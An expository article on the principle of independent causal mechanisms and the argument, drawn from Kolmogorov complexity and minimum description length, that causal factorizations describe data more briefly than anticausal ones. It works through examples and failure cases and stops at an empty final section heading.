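# Independent causal mechanisms and the claim that causal factorizations are the shortest descriptions of data

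## Mechanisms, factorizations and description length

The principle of independent mechanisms is the assumption that the separate causal processes that generate a system's variables neither influence one another nor carry information about one another. Economists worked with part of this idea in the 1940s, and computer scientists later used it to develop methods for telling cause from effect. If the principle holds, describing data from causes to effects should take fewer bits than describing it from effects to causes.

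### Altitude and temperature

The usual example is a table of weather stations with two columns, altitude (A) and average annual temperature (T). Mooij and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, used German stations that lie between 0 and 2,960 metres. It gets colder by roughly 1 °C for every 100 metres of height. The joint distribution P(A, T) gives the probability of each combination of altitude and temperature, and there are two ways to split it:

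P(A, T) = P(A) × P(T given A)

P(A, T) = P(T) × P(A given T)

Both factorizations are exact, so a computer could draw an altitude and then a temperature given that altitude, or a temperature and then an altitude given that temperature, and the data in the two resulting tables would follow the same distribution.

The difference shows when something changes. If a city were raised by 500 metres, air pressure would still fall with height and the winds would still blow as before, so the city would take on the temperature normal for its new altitude. This would change P(A), because one more city would be at high altitude, but P(T given A) would stay the same. Heating the city with radiators instead would raise its temperature without changing its altitude. No physical process determines a city's altitude from its temperature, so P(A given T) is a by-product of where people built their cities and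 how air cools with height.

Suppose every station is either high or low and either cold or mild, and that a high station is cold with probability 0.9 and a low one with probability 0.2. In a country where half the stations are high, 55% of all stations are cold, and 82% of the cold ones are high. In a flatter country, where a tenth of the stations are high, 27% are cold, and 33% of those are high. Altitude affects temperature in the same way in both countries, but P(high given cold) drops from 0.82 to 0.33 because, by Bayes' rule, it also depends on P(A).

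In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) make the same comparison between Austria and Switzerland, and they call P(T given A) invariant or close to it. Latitude is one reason it might not be exactly invariant. Germany's mountains all lie in the south, as Mooij and colleagues point out, so a high station there is also a southern one. This makes latitude a possible confounder, a variable that affects both altitude and temperature. Being further south ought to make the high stations warmer, yet they are colder, which suggests that the direct effect of altitude dominates. But a P(T given A) estimated from German stations still includes some of the effect of latitude, and it would be slightly different in a country with its mountains in the north.

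### Mechanisms, interventions and environments

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. The graph here is A → T. A **mechanism** is the conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes. If a variable has no causes in the graph, its mechanism is its own distribution, so the mechanisms here are P(A) and P(T given A). The **causal factorization** is the joint distribution written as the product of all the mechanisms. The **anticausal factorization**, P(T) × P(A given T), is the same distribution written with the cause conditioned on the effect.

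An **intervention** is a change to one or more mechanisms from outside. A hard intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value regardless of its causes, and a soft one changes how the variable responds to its causes or how noisy the response is. Druzdzel and Simon (1993), in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*, give an example with three equations: one for the share of drunk drivers, one for accidents (which depend on drunk driving) and one for the death rate in accidents (which depends on the number of accidents). A compulsory seat belt law changes the third equation and leaves drunk driving and accidents as they were. Replacing the first equation with the sum of the first and third gives a system with exactly the same solutions, but it is no longer obvious which equations the law should change, or how. Druzdzel and Simon therefore regard the notion of a mechanism as semantic, since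 identifying the equations that correspond to real processes requires knowledge of roads and drivers that algebra cannot supply.

An **environment** is a setting, such as a country, a hospital or a year, with its own distribution of the same variables. Environments matter most when a learner has to predict one variable, the label, from others, the features. An **invariant feature** is one whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. A **spurious feature** predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label can change in other environments. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) mentions image classifiers that may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, then grass is a good predictor of "cow" in those photographs but not in photographs taken on a beach, while the animal's shape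 is a good predictor in both. In the two invented countries, altitude is an invariant feature for predicting temperature, but temperature is not an invariant feature for predicting altitude.

In its usual form, the principle is that a system consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". Schölkopf and colleagues separate this into two claims. The claim about influence is that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. From this they derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that a small change between environments usually alters only a few mechanisms. The claim about information is that knowing one mechanism doesn't help in working out another. Both claims concern mechanisms, and the variables themselves can still be dependent. Altitude and temperature, for example, depend strongly on each other, but the way stations are spread over altitudes should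 be independent of the law by which air cools.

The claim about influence is the older of the two. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, compared economic relations to the parts of a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road would yield an accurate formula linking the gas pedal to top speed, but the formula could fail as soon as any working part changed. It therefore has little "autonomy", a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more, because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens in the others. In 1953 Herbert Simon based a test of causal order on the same idea. As Hoover (2006) reconstructs it in *Causality in Economics and Econometrics*, the true order is the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention. Haavelmo had also proposed, in 1943,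 to predict the effect of a policy by modifying one equation and keeping the rest. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces his own "do-operator", now the standard notation for interventions, back to that proposal through Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, who in 1960 deleted the equation altogether. Schölkopf, who developed the present version of the principle with Dominik Janzing and Jonas Peters, suggests that their contribution may lie in joining this tradition to the claim about information. The claim about influence is still an assumption. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of three frameworks, treats autonomy as the link between observed data and interventions and warns that real systems do not always guarantee it. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) recommends treating modularity as an approximation.

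### Why independence tests cannot orient a pair

Simon's test can be used only when something changes. When there is only one data set from one environment, as is often the case, the traditional tool is a test of conditional independence. It relies on the causal Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects, given its direct causes.

In the graph X → Z ← Y, where X and Y both cause Z, X and Y are independent but generally become dependent once Z is known. For example, if either of two faults can stop a car and the car has stopped, ruling out one fault makes the other more likely. In the chain X → Z → Y, X and Y are dependent but become independent once Z is known. Independence tests can therefore tell a common effect from a chain, but they can't tell the chain from its reversal, X ← Z ← Y, because both graphs imply only that X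 and Y are independent given Z. Graphs that imply the same set of independences are **Markov equivalent**.

The method fails for two variables, because X → Y and Y → X imply no independences and every joint distribution of X and Y fits both. Schölkopf's example is the correlation between the number of storks and the human birth rate across European countries. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. We can't tell which is right from such data, however much we have, without further assumptions. A causal structure is **identifiable** if, under the assumptions made, it is the only one that fits the distribution. The direction between two variables is not identifiable if we assume only the Markov condition.

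Hoover works through a linear case, which can be illustrated with simple numbers. Let X be Gaussian with variance 1, and let Y equal X plus independent Gaussian noise, also of variance 1, so that Y has variance 2. A second recipe gives the same joint distribution: draw Y from a Gaussian with variance 2, then set X to half of Y plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/2. Each recipe has three parameters, and nothing in the data favours either.

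Suppose the variance of X rises to 3 in a new environment, while the way Y responds to X stays the same. Only one number changes in the first recipe, but all three change in the second: the variance of Y goes from 2 to 4, the coefficient from 1/2 to 3/4, and the noise variance from 1/2 to 3/4. This comparison applies Simon's criterion, and it required a second environment.

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, count Markov equivalence among the fundamental limits of methods based on independence tests, which often leave a large class of graphs and no way to choose among them. They turned to the claim that mechanisms contain no information about each other, which applies even when nothing changes. This claim needs a definition of shared information that covers fixed objects, such as the law by which air cools, because the ordinary statistical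 measure applies only to random variables.

### Measuring the length of a description

**Kolmogorov complexity** measures the information in a single object. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts, on some fixed universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer). A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain the flips. The complexity of a probability distribution is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

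The length depends on the programming language, but only up to an **additive constant**. A Python program will run on a machine built for another language if a Python interpreter precedes it, so switching languages adds at most the interpreter's length, which is the same for every string. Theorems in this field therefore hold "up to a constant". This is harmless for strings that grow without limit but a real weakness for particular objects, because a difference of 50 bits between two descriptions could vanish or change sign with the choice of language. Janzing and Schölkopf concede that the threshold for calling two fixed real-life objects dependent will depend heavily on the context.

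**Algorithmic mutual information** is the number of bits that a joint description saves:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), up to a constant.

Two copies of the same thousand coin flips share about a thousand bits, since a joint program needs to contain the flips only once. Two identical strings share much less information if a short program can print them. Janzing and Schölkopf give the example of two people who are each asked for 1,000 binary digits and both write down the digits of π. The match is little evidence that they colluded, because each could easily have thought of π alone.

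Two objects are **algorithmically independent** if their algorithmic mutual information is zero up to a constant. For the mechanisms P(A) and P(T given A), this means that one program describing both is no shorter than two separate programs combined, which should normally be the case. If the stations clustered around 1,137 metres and the cooling law also had a kink at exactly 1,137 metres, the joint program could save a few bits by storing that number once, and the coincidence would call for an explanation.

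No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, and researchers have samples, not true distributions. In practice they use a **two-part code**, which Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, write as L(M) + L(D given M), where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe a model M and L(D given M) is the number needed to describe the data D with the model's help. The best model is the one with the smallest total. For example, if a bent coin lands heads in 900 of 1,000 flips, listing the flips one by one takes 1,000 bits. Stating the number of heads takes about 10 bits, and a code tuned to that bias then needs about 469 bits for the flips, so the total is under 480. A model with more parameters would be better only if it saved more bits on the data than its extra parameters took to state. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this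 total is computable, but only because the researcher has limited the search to a chosen class of models, and a different class can give a different answer.

Altitude and temperature can be described in two orders, so there are two total description lengths to compare. The first comes from describing the altitudes and then the temperatures given the altitudes, and the second from describing the temperatures and then the altitudes given the temperatures. Janzing and Schölkopf postulated that describing each mechanism separately gives the shortest description of the true distribution. Proofs and data with a known causal direction are needed to establish whether the causal factorization gives a shorter description than the anticausal one, by how much, and under which assumptions.

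If the causal factorization is the shorter description, would a learner that prefers simple solutions find it and use it, relying on the cow's shape and ignoring the grass?

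## The argument that the causal factorization is shortest

Janzing and Schölkopf start with single objects and turn to probability distributions later. They represent each object, such as a text or a genome, as a binary string, and these strings are the nodes of a causal graph. Their **algorithmic model of causality** assumes that a short program computes each string from its direct causes and a noise string that represents all other influences. It also assumes that the noise strings are algorithmically independent of one another.

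Suppose two scribes copy the same manuscript. A short program produces each copy from the manuscript and a list of that scribe's slips, and neither list helps describe the other. Janzing and Schölkopf support this model with the version of the Church–Turing thesis in which a Turing machine can simulate every real-world process. Mathematicians can define pairs of strings with no computable link, for example by letting y be the Kolmogorov complexity of x, but it is hard to believe that a real mechanism could produce such a pair.

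From this model they prove the **algorithmic Markov condition**: given the shortest description of its direct causes, a string has no further information in common with its non-effects. Once we have the manuscript, one copy is no help in describing the other, because only the slips remain to be described. An equivalent form of the condition is

K(x₁, …, xₙ) = K(x₁ given pa₁\*) + … + K(xₙ given paₙ\*), up to a constant,

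where paⱼ\* is the shortest program that outputs the direct causes of xⱼ. The proof adds the noise strings to the graph as extra nodes. In this larger graph a short program computes every original string from its direct causes, so no other string can add anything, and the noise strings are independent by assumption. The larger graph therefore satisfies the condition, and another theorem, on the equivalence of its different forms, carries the result back to the original graph.

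Requiring the programs to be short implicitly assumes something about mechanisms. A long program contains information itself, so if the same long program produced two otherwise unconnected strings, they would share information even though the graph has no arrow between them. Janzing and Schölkopf would add a causal link in this case, because they think similar mechanisms need an explanation. They also allow long programs, provided the programs are independent of each other. They admit that deriving this independence from the Markov condition would be circular, because the proof of the condition assumes it, so they adopt the independence of mechanisms as a first principle.

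### Why ideal compression of the data gives a tie

If x causes y, the algorithmic Markov condition gives a total description length of K(x) + K(y given x\*). The total for the opposite direction is K(y) + K(x given y\*). By the symmetry of information, both totals equal K(x, y) up to a constant for any two strings. For example, let x be a thousand coin flips and let y be the same flips followed by a hundred new ones. Describing x and then y takes 1,000 + 100 bits, and describing y and then x takes 1,100 + 0 bits.

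Marx and Vreeken point out that the algorithmic Markov condition therefore cannot distinguish between Markov equivalent graphs, just as independence tests cannot. Ideal compressions of the data in the two orders would be equally long, so any difference must come from the distributions that generated the data.

### The postulate about mechanisms

Suppose that X causes Y. Picture a source that emits x-values according to P(X), and a machine that turns each of them into a y-value according to P(Y given X). The source and the machine are objects too, and the two mechanisms are their relevant properties. If the mechanisms had many bits in common, Janzing and Schölkopf would infer a link between the designs of the source and the machine, over and above the x-values that pass between them. When the causal graph is unknown, they prefer a graph that needs no such link. This leads to the **shortest-description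 postulate**:

K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) = the sum of K(P(Xⱼ given its direct causes)) over all j, up to a constant.

The shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of its mechanisms. Lemeire and Dirkx stated this first and used it mainly to justify **faithfulness**, the common assumption that a distribution has only the conditional independences that its causal graph implies.

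Janzing and Schölkopf also draw a graph that shows where the assumption enters. Each mechanism, here the source and the machine, has its own node, with an arrow to the observations it helps produce and no arrows leading in. The algorithmic Markov condition makes nodes without causes or other connections independent, so drawing the mechanisms this way already assumes that they are independent. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing, 2025) therefore uses the name "independence of mechanisms" for this way of drawing the graph.

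Given the postulate, the comparison between the two factorizations takes one line:

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y given X)) = K(P(X, Y)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X given Y)), up to a constant.

The equality is the postulate, applied to the graph X → Y. The inequality is a theorem that holds for any distribution, because a short program can multiply P(Y) by P(X given Y) to get the joint distribution. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2026) states the result as the same weak inequality between the two factorizations. The difference between the two totals is the algorithmic mutual information of P(Y) and P(X given Y). This difference can be zero, so the general theory shows only that the causal factorization is never longer by more than a constant. To show that it is shorter, we have to look at particular kinds of mechanism.

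Lemeire and Janzing (2013), in *Replacing Causal Faithfulness with Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals*, justify the postulate itself with Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives positive probability to every object with a finite description and favours simple ones. The usual defence of faithfulness instead assumes that probability is spread smoothly over all parameter values, so any exact special value has probability zero. As a result, faithfulness sometimes leads researchers to reject a graph just because it contains a simple mechanism, such as a deterministic one. Under the shortest-description postulate, only a match between different mechanisms counts against a graph. This argument still only describes what we should expect if mechanisms arise separately, and reversible or finely tuned systems can violate that expectation.

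Sometimes neither direction satisfies the postulate. Let Z be a fixed random string of n bits, and let X and Y be noisy copies of it, made bit by bit. Because Z never varies, X and Y are statistically independent, so a description in either order consists of P(X) and P(Y). Each takes n bits because it has to specify Z, for a total of 2n. The joint distribution has a complexity of only n, because a program needs to contain Z just once. The two directions therefore tie on length and both violate the postulate, while the graph with Z as a common cause satisfies it. When no graph over the observed variables satisfies the postulate, Janzing and Schölkopf suspect a hidden common cause, selection bias or a causal loop.

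### Two Gaussians and a sigmoid

Janzing and Schölkopf's main example has a binary cause and a continuous effect. X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and mean μ + λX. Changing X from −1 to 1 therefore only shifts Y by 2λ. If λ is large enough compared with σ, a histogram of Y has two humps, one on each side of μ.

In the causal factorization, P(X) is the distribution of a fair coin, which takes only a constant number of bits to describe. Describing P(Y given X) requires μ, λ and σ. At ten bits each, these three take 30 bits in total.

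The anticausal factorization starts with P(Y), an equal mixture of two Gaussians, which again requires μ, λ and σ and costs 30 bits. Bayes' rule then gives

P(X = 1 given y) = ½ (1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²)).

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its midpoint is μ and λ/σ² determines its steepness, so describing it takes another two numbers, or 20 bits. The anticausal factorization takes 50 bits in total, and 20 of them are redundant, because anyone who has the description of P(Y) can calculate the midpoint and the steepness from it.

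With μ = 0, λ = 2 and σ = 1, the humps are at −2 and 2. The sigmoid is centered at exactly 0, halfway between them, and its steepness is exactly 2. If Y caused X, nothing would explain why the sigmoid's parameters fit the distribution of Y so precisely. Janzing and Schölkopf note that this coincidence is enough to reject Y → X, even before we examine X → Y.

They then "detune" the sigmoid by choosing its parameters independently of those of P(Y). Suppose we keep the humps where they are but move the sigmoid's midpoint to 1.3 and change its steepness to 3.1. About a quarter of the right-hand hump now belongs to X = −1, so the distribution of Y given X = −1 consists of a whole hump on the left and a piece of another on the right. The joint distribution has become more complex. Janzing and Schölkopf list six parameters for it, but the sigmoid depends on only two numbers, so five are enough and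 the joint distribution takes 50 bits to describe. The description that starts with Y also takes 50 bits, none of them redundant, which makes Y → X a plausible hypothesis. The description that starts with X takes 60 bits, because P(Y given X) depends on all five numbers and P(X), which is no longer a fair coin, needs a sixth. The sixth number is redundant because only one value of P(X = 1) makes the two conditional distributions of Y combine into a pair of Gaussians.

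The binary variable can also come out as the effect. *Distinguishing Cause and Effect via Second Order Exponential Models* (Janzing, Sun and Schölkopf, 2009) gives a case in which Y is Gaussian and X is 1 whenever Y exceeds a threshold, as with an alarm that goes off above a certain temperature. Describing P(Y) and then P(X | Y) takes three numbers: the mean, the standard deviation and the threshold. Describing P(X) and then P(Y | X) takes four, because the two pieces of the cut Gaussian depend on all three of those numbers and P(X) needs one more. That fourth number is again redundant, since only one value of P(X = 1) joins the pieces into a Gaussian.

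| Joint distribution | Bits, starting with X | Bits, starting with Y | Bits for the joint distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| X shifts a Gaussian Y | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Two humps with a detuned sigmoid | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| X is 1 when a Gaussian Y exceeds a threshold | 40 | 30 | 30 |

These figures leave out the bits needed to write down the formulas for a Gaussian and a sigmoid. In the theory, those bits are part of the additive constant, which could easily outweigh a difference of 10 or 20 bits. The difference grows with precision, though. The error in an estimated parameter is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so k observations justify about ½ log₂ k bits per parameter, and ten bits correspond to roughly a million observations. Janzing and colleagues prove that, for typical parameter values, the information shared in the wrong direction grows at least as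 fast as the logarithm of the sample size. Their proof covers a family of models that includes the two-Gaussian example and comes arbitrarily close to the threshold example. This growth is slow, so with a few hundred observations and a handful of parameters, the constant could still outweigh the difference.

### How large the difference can be

A short lemma by Janzing and Schölkopf puts a ceiling on the difference. For every joint distribution,

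K(P(Y)) + K(P(X given Y)) ≤ 2 × [K(P(X)) + K(P(Y given X))], up to a constant.

Neither factorization of a distribution can be more than twice as long as the other. A short program can compute P(Y) from the joint distribution by summing over x, and can compute P(X given Y) by dividing. The shortest description of each is therefore no longer than K(P(X, Y)), and together they are at most twice that length. The joint distribution's shortest description is no longer than those of P(X) and P(Y given X) together, because multiplying these two distributions gives the joint distribution. The anticausal factorization is therefore at most twice as long as the causal one. The proof doesn't depend on which variable is the cause, so the same limit holds with X and Y swapped. In the two-Gaussian example, the limit is 60 bits and the anticausal factorization takes 50.

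Janzing and Schölkopf also construct distributions that reach the upper bound, where the difference is too large for a constant to account for. Let X and Y be strings of 1,000 bits, and let c and d be two random strings of the same length that act as settings. For illustration, suppose each bit of X is 1 with probability 0.2 or 0.6, depending on the matching bit of c. Each bit of Y copies the matching bit of X with an error rate of 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the matching bit of d. Describing P(X) requires c, which takes 1,000 bits, and describing P(Y given X) requires d, which takes another 1,000.

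In the anticausal factorization, both factors depend on both settings. A bit of Y is 1 with probability 0.26, 0.38, 0.58 or 0.54, depending on which of the four combinations of settings applies at that position. Describing P(Y) therefore requires all of c and all of d, which takes 2,000 bits. P(X given Y) also has four different forms and requires another 2,000 bits. The total is 4,000 bits, compared with 2,000 for the causal factorization. If both error rates were the same, d would no longer matter, and the totals would be 2,000 bits for the anticausal factorization and 1,000 for the causal one.

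The construction relies on a counting argument. If there are N possible sources and M possible machines, there can be N × M possible distributions of the effect and N × M possible backward conditionals, so picking one of each takes more bits than picking one source and one machine. Detecting the difference doesn't require an enormous sample, because the number of observations needed to recover the settings grows only with the logarithm of the strings' length. But the difference is large in this example because each mechanism has a thousand arbitrary settings. When a few numbers describe both mechanisms, as in the two-Gaussian example, the difference in bits is small even if the ratio is close to two.

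### From distributions to samples

The postulate is about the complexity of the true distributions, while a two-part code describes a model and then the data. Marx and Vreeken connect the two. They consider a code that describes P(X), then x with the help of P(X), then P(Y given X), and finally y with the help of x and P(Y given X). Their theorem gives the expected length of this description when x and y are drawn from the joint distribution:

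K(P(X)) + K(P(Y given X)) + H(X, Y), up to a constant.

H(X, Y) is the Shannon entropy of the joint distribution, which is the average number of bits an ideal code for that distribution uses to encode one draw. The theorem covers distributions with finitely many possible values and rational probabilities.

The proof relies on the known result that if a program already has access to a distribution, describing a value drawn from it takes, on average, as many bits as the distribution's entropy, up to a constant. Describing the data then takes H(X) + H(Y given X) bits if x comes first and H(Y) + H(X given Y) bits if y comes first, and both sums equal H(X, Y). The two descriptions therefore differ in expected length only through the complexities that the postulate compares. If we round Y to finitely many values in the two-Gaussian example, the expected lengths are about 30 + H(X, Y) and 50 + H(X,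 Y).

This doesn't contradict the symmetry of information. An ideal compression of the data can reuse anything it has already described, so after P(Y) it wouldn't need to describe the sigmoid's midpoint and steepness again. The two-part code has to describe P(X given Y) from scratch, which accounts for the 20 extra bits. Marx and Vreeken warn that the difference can vanish if the code is allowed to use the data it has already transmitted to describe the conditional distribution. This saves nothing in the causal order, because the x-values contain no information about P(Y given X). In the anticausal order, the y-values show where the humps are, which helps to locate the sigmoid. The anticausal description therefore gets shorter and may no longer be the longer of the two.

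The theorem also assumes that the models are the true distributions. A finite sample gives only estimates, and Janzing and Schölkopf had earlier doubted that comparing two-part codes for estimates follows from the algorithmic Markov condition. An estimate of P(Y given X) depends on where the sampled x-values lie, so two estimated mechanisms can share information even when the true ones don't. Marx and Vreeken's result leaves this problem open. According to Brogueira and Figueiredo, the approximation is valid if the model class is rich enough to capture the mechanisms and the sample is representative, but they also argue that existing scores barely measure the complexity of the cause.

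Janzing and Schölkopf are uneasy about using the complexity of a "true" distribution. A coin's probability of heads could be a number that no program can compute, which would make the distribution's complexity infinite, and it would be odd to call the coin simple if the probability were 1/π. They propose describing probabilities only to a limited accuracy. They also develop a version of the argument without true distributions, which applies the algorithmic Markov condition to the graph whose nodes are the source, the machine and the individual observations.

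Two observations can be enough to tell cause from effect. Suppose a source emits the same random string of 1,000 digits twice, and a machine cuts 100 digits off the end of the first copy and 100 off the beginning of the second. If the input X causes the output Y, then once we know the second input, the first input should tell us nothing more about the second output. This holds because the two inputs are identical. If Y caused X, then once we know the second output, the first output should tell us nothing more about the second input. But the first output contains the opening 100 digits of the second input, which the second output lacks. The hypothesis Y → X can't account for this shared information, so we should reject it. We can infer the direction despite the symmetry of information because the same source and the same machine produced both observations.

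### Additive noise

Many methods for telling cause from effect model the effect as a function of the cause plus independent noise, Y = f(X) + E. For most choices of f and of the distributions of X and E, no model of the same form fits in the other direction, so researchers take the direction that fits as the causal one. Janzing and Steudel (2009), in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, justify this inference without the false assumption that every mechanism in nature has additive noise. They show that if Y is the cause and the mechanism that produces X from Y has some other form, the joint distribution can fit an additive-noise model from X to Y only if P(Y) and P(X given Y) are adjusted to each other.

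If the model fits, the logarithm of the joint density is log p(x) + log p_E(y − f(x)), where p_E is the density of the noise. Only the last term contains y, and it depends on x and y only through y − f(x). Differentiating it once by x and once by y therefore gives −f′(x) times its second derivative by y. If we write the joint density as p(y) × p(x given y) and rearrange, we get

d²/dy² log p(y) = −∂²/∂y² log p(x given y) − (1/f′(x)) × ∂²/∂x∂y log p(x given y).

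The right-hand side contains only P(X given Y) and the slope of f. The equation holds for every x, so we can pick one x₀ where the slope isn't zero. If we know P(X given Y) and f′(x₀), we can calculate the curvature of log p(y) at every point. We then need only the slope of log p(y) at one point to determine p(y), because the total probability has to be 1. So the backward conditional and a few numbers determine all of p(y), which might otherwise have taken hundreds of bits to describe.

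Janzing and Steudel's first theorem states that P(Y) and P(X given Y) share at least K(P(Y)) bits, minus the bits needed to describe those few numbers. The 2015 paper *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* turns this into a rule for additive noise, which rejects Y → X whenever P(Y) has a high description length. Janzing and Steudel also prove a discrete version, in which X and Y take values from 0 to m − 1, m is prime and addition wraps around. The shared information is at least K(P(Y)) − 2 log₂ m. With m = 101, P(Y) has 100 free probabilities. If each takes ten bits, P(Y) takes 1,000 bits and the two distributions share at least 987 of them, up to a constant.

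The argument depends on P(Y) being complex. When X and the noise are Gaussian and f is linear, P(Y) is Gaussian too, and its mean and variance describe it completely. Janzing and Steudel show that someone who knows P(X given Y) still needs two numbers to determine P(Y), so knowing P(X given Y) doesn't shorten the description of P(Y). This agrees with Hoover's linear Gaussian example, where the data favoured neither direction.

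Real data never fit an additive-noise model exactly, so Janzing and Steudel extend the discrete theorem to distributions that come close to one. This lowers the guaranteed amount of shared information by m bits plus a small term for the precision ε, which would still leave well over 800 bits in the example with 101 values. But the theorem requires the noise to be almost perfectly independent of X. With m = 101 and ε set to a thousandth, the mutual information between X and the noise can be at most about 3 × 10⁻³². They estimate that a sample of n observations can measure this quantity to an accuracy of about 1/n, so confirming the condition would take more than 10³¹ observations.

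## When independence of mechanisms can be expected and when it fails

The shortest-description postulate assumes that mechanisms share no information, which we can't verify with mathematics alone. The usual defence is that nature "chooses" each mechanism separately. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) illustrates this with a real experiment in which a ball rolls down a slope and then along a level track. The ball's starting position is the cause, and its speed on the level track is the effect. An experimenter can change where the ball is released without changing the track, or rebuild the track without changing where the ball is released. To change the distribution of speeds while keeping P(position given speed) the same, the experimenter would have to adjust both the release positions and the track in matching ways.

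According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), when a cause and a mechanism aren't matched to each other, their irregularities add up in the effect instead of partly cancelling. In *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward give physical reasons why so many things vary independently. Forces weaken with distance, everyday objects are electrically neutral, and the Earth's gravity is far stronger than the pull between neighbouring objects. These facts also give some reason to expect that a source and a machine with separate histories won't match, but they don't help when the two share a history.

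### Initial states and dynamical laws

In *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics*, Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf postulate more generally that a state s and the mechanism M that will act on it are algorithmically independent if s is prepared without knowledge of M.

Take a closed system with finitely many states and a law D that maps states one-to-one. Since s is independent of D, knowing D doesn't shorten the description of s. Anyone who knows D can compute s from the final state D(s) and the other way round, so the two states are equally complex given D. And D(s) can't be simpler on its own than it is given D. In symbols:

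K(s) = K(s given D\*) = K(D(s) given D\*) ≤ K(D(s)), up to a constant.

If we treat the complexity of a state as its entropy, as the physicist Charles Bennett did, entropy can't decrease when the initial state and the law are independent. Suppose 600 gas particles fill a block of 20 by 30 cells in the corner of a grid of 100 by 100. The block's side lengths describe this state in about 9 bits, whereas a typical arrangement of 600 particles on the grid takes about 3,300. The gas can spread out under a law unrelated to its initial state. A typical arrangement could gather in the corner only if it shared more than 3,000 bits of information with the law and the length of time it acts.

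The argument extends to cause and effect through an open system, where the law acts on the system and its environment together. For a fixed environment, the law defines a mechanism that turns the system's initial state into its final state. If the initial state is independent of the law and the environment taken together, it is also independent of this mechanism. With many copies of the system, P(cause) is likewise independent of P(effect given cause). In one toy model, particles fly at a bumpy wall and bounce back at slightly different heights. Only their heights after the collision contain information about the bumps.

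The laws in this argument are reversible, so the argument gets a direction of time only by applying the postulate to initial states and not to final ones. It shows that the arrow of time and the asymmetry between cause and effect can rest on one assumption, but it doesn't prove that assumption. Weinberger and colleagues draw a similar connection to the common scientific practice of treating initial conditions as free to vary while the laws stay fixed.

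### The linear Gaussian tie

The postulate can hold without identifying the causal direction. Hoover's linear Gaussian pair takes three parameters to describe in either direction, and each set determines the other. If the causal parameters are arbitrary, so are the anticausal ones, and neither description contains any redundancy.

The exception is narrow, because a linear model with independent noise fits in at most one direction if either the cause or the noise is non-Gaussian. For example, let X and the noise be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let Y be their sum. The noise has the same range for every value of X. But X can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 if Y is 1, and only between 0.9 and 1 if Y is 1.9, so the noise in a linear model that predicts X from Y depends on Y. When the distributions are almost Gaussian, though, the difference between the two directions is small, and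 detecting it takes a large sample.

### Hidden causes, selection and feedback

A hidden common cause can mislead us without visibly violating the postulate. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, describe a hidden variable that affects two observed ones. Suppose the hidden variable is the severity of an illness. Each unit of severity raises the dose of a drug by 0.8 and the length of the hospital stay by 0.5, while each unit of the drug shortens the stay by 0.4. Severity contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the covariance between dose and stay, and the drug's effect cancels this exactly. Dose and stay are then independent in the data, even though the drug shortens the stay. A graph with no arrow between them describes the data perfectly and satisfies the postulate.

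The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellations have probability zero. Soares and colleagues object that near-cancellations have positive probability and look the same as exact ones in a finite sample. If the drug's effect were −0.39 instead of the −0.4 that cancels exactly, it would take about 40,000 patients for the remaining correlation to reach the usual threshold of significance. Description length would also provide little evidence of the near-cancellation. If the effect could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, using the other two coefficients to narrow it to within 0.01 of −0.4 would save only six or seven bits. Soares and colleagues propose assuming that the strength of an observed association limits the strength of the causal effect, and learning that limit from randomised trials on similar problems, so their remedy depends on such trials existing.

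Selection can make the postulate favour the wrong causal direction. Suppose altitude (A) and temperature (T) are jointly Gaussian across weather stations, and someone removes every station with an average temperature above 8 °C. Among the remaining stations, P(T) is a Gaussian cut off at 8 °C and P(A given T) is unchanged, so these two factors share no information. But P(A) now depends on the law relating temperature to altitude, because few low stations remain, and P(T given A) also contains the cut-off. The postulate would therefore favour temperature as the cause of altitude. The best defence is to know how the sample was selected and to include the selection in the causal graph as an effect of temperature.

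Feedback raises a different problem, since there may be no graph without loops that describes the system. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, mention a ring of dominoes in which each piece can knock over either neighbour, so the causal order depends on which piece someone pushes and in which direction. Specifying the set-up sometimes helps. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without distinguishing causes from effects, but Weinberger and colleagues point out that if a rigid box fixes the volume and a heat bath fixes the temperature, both are causes of the pressure.

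### Systems tuned to their inputs

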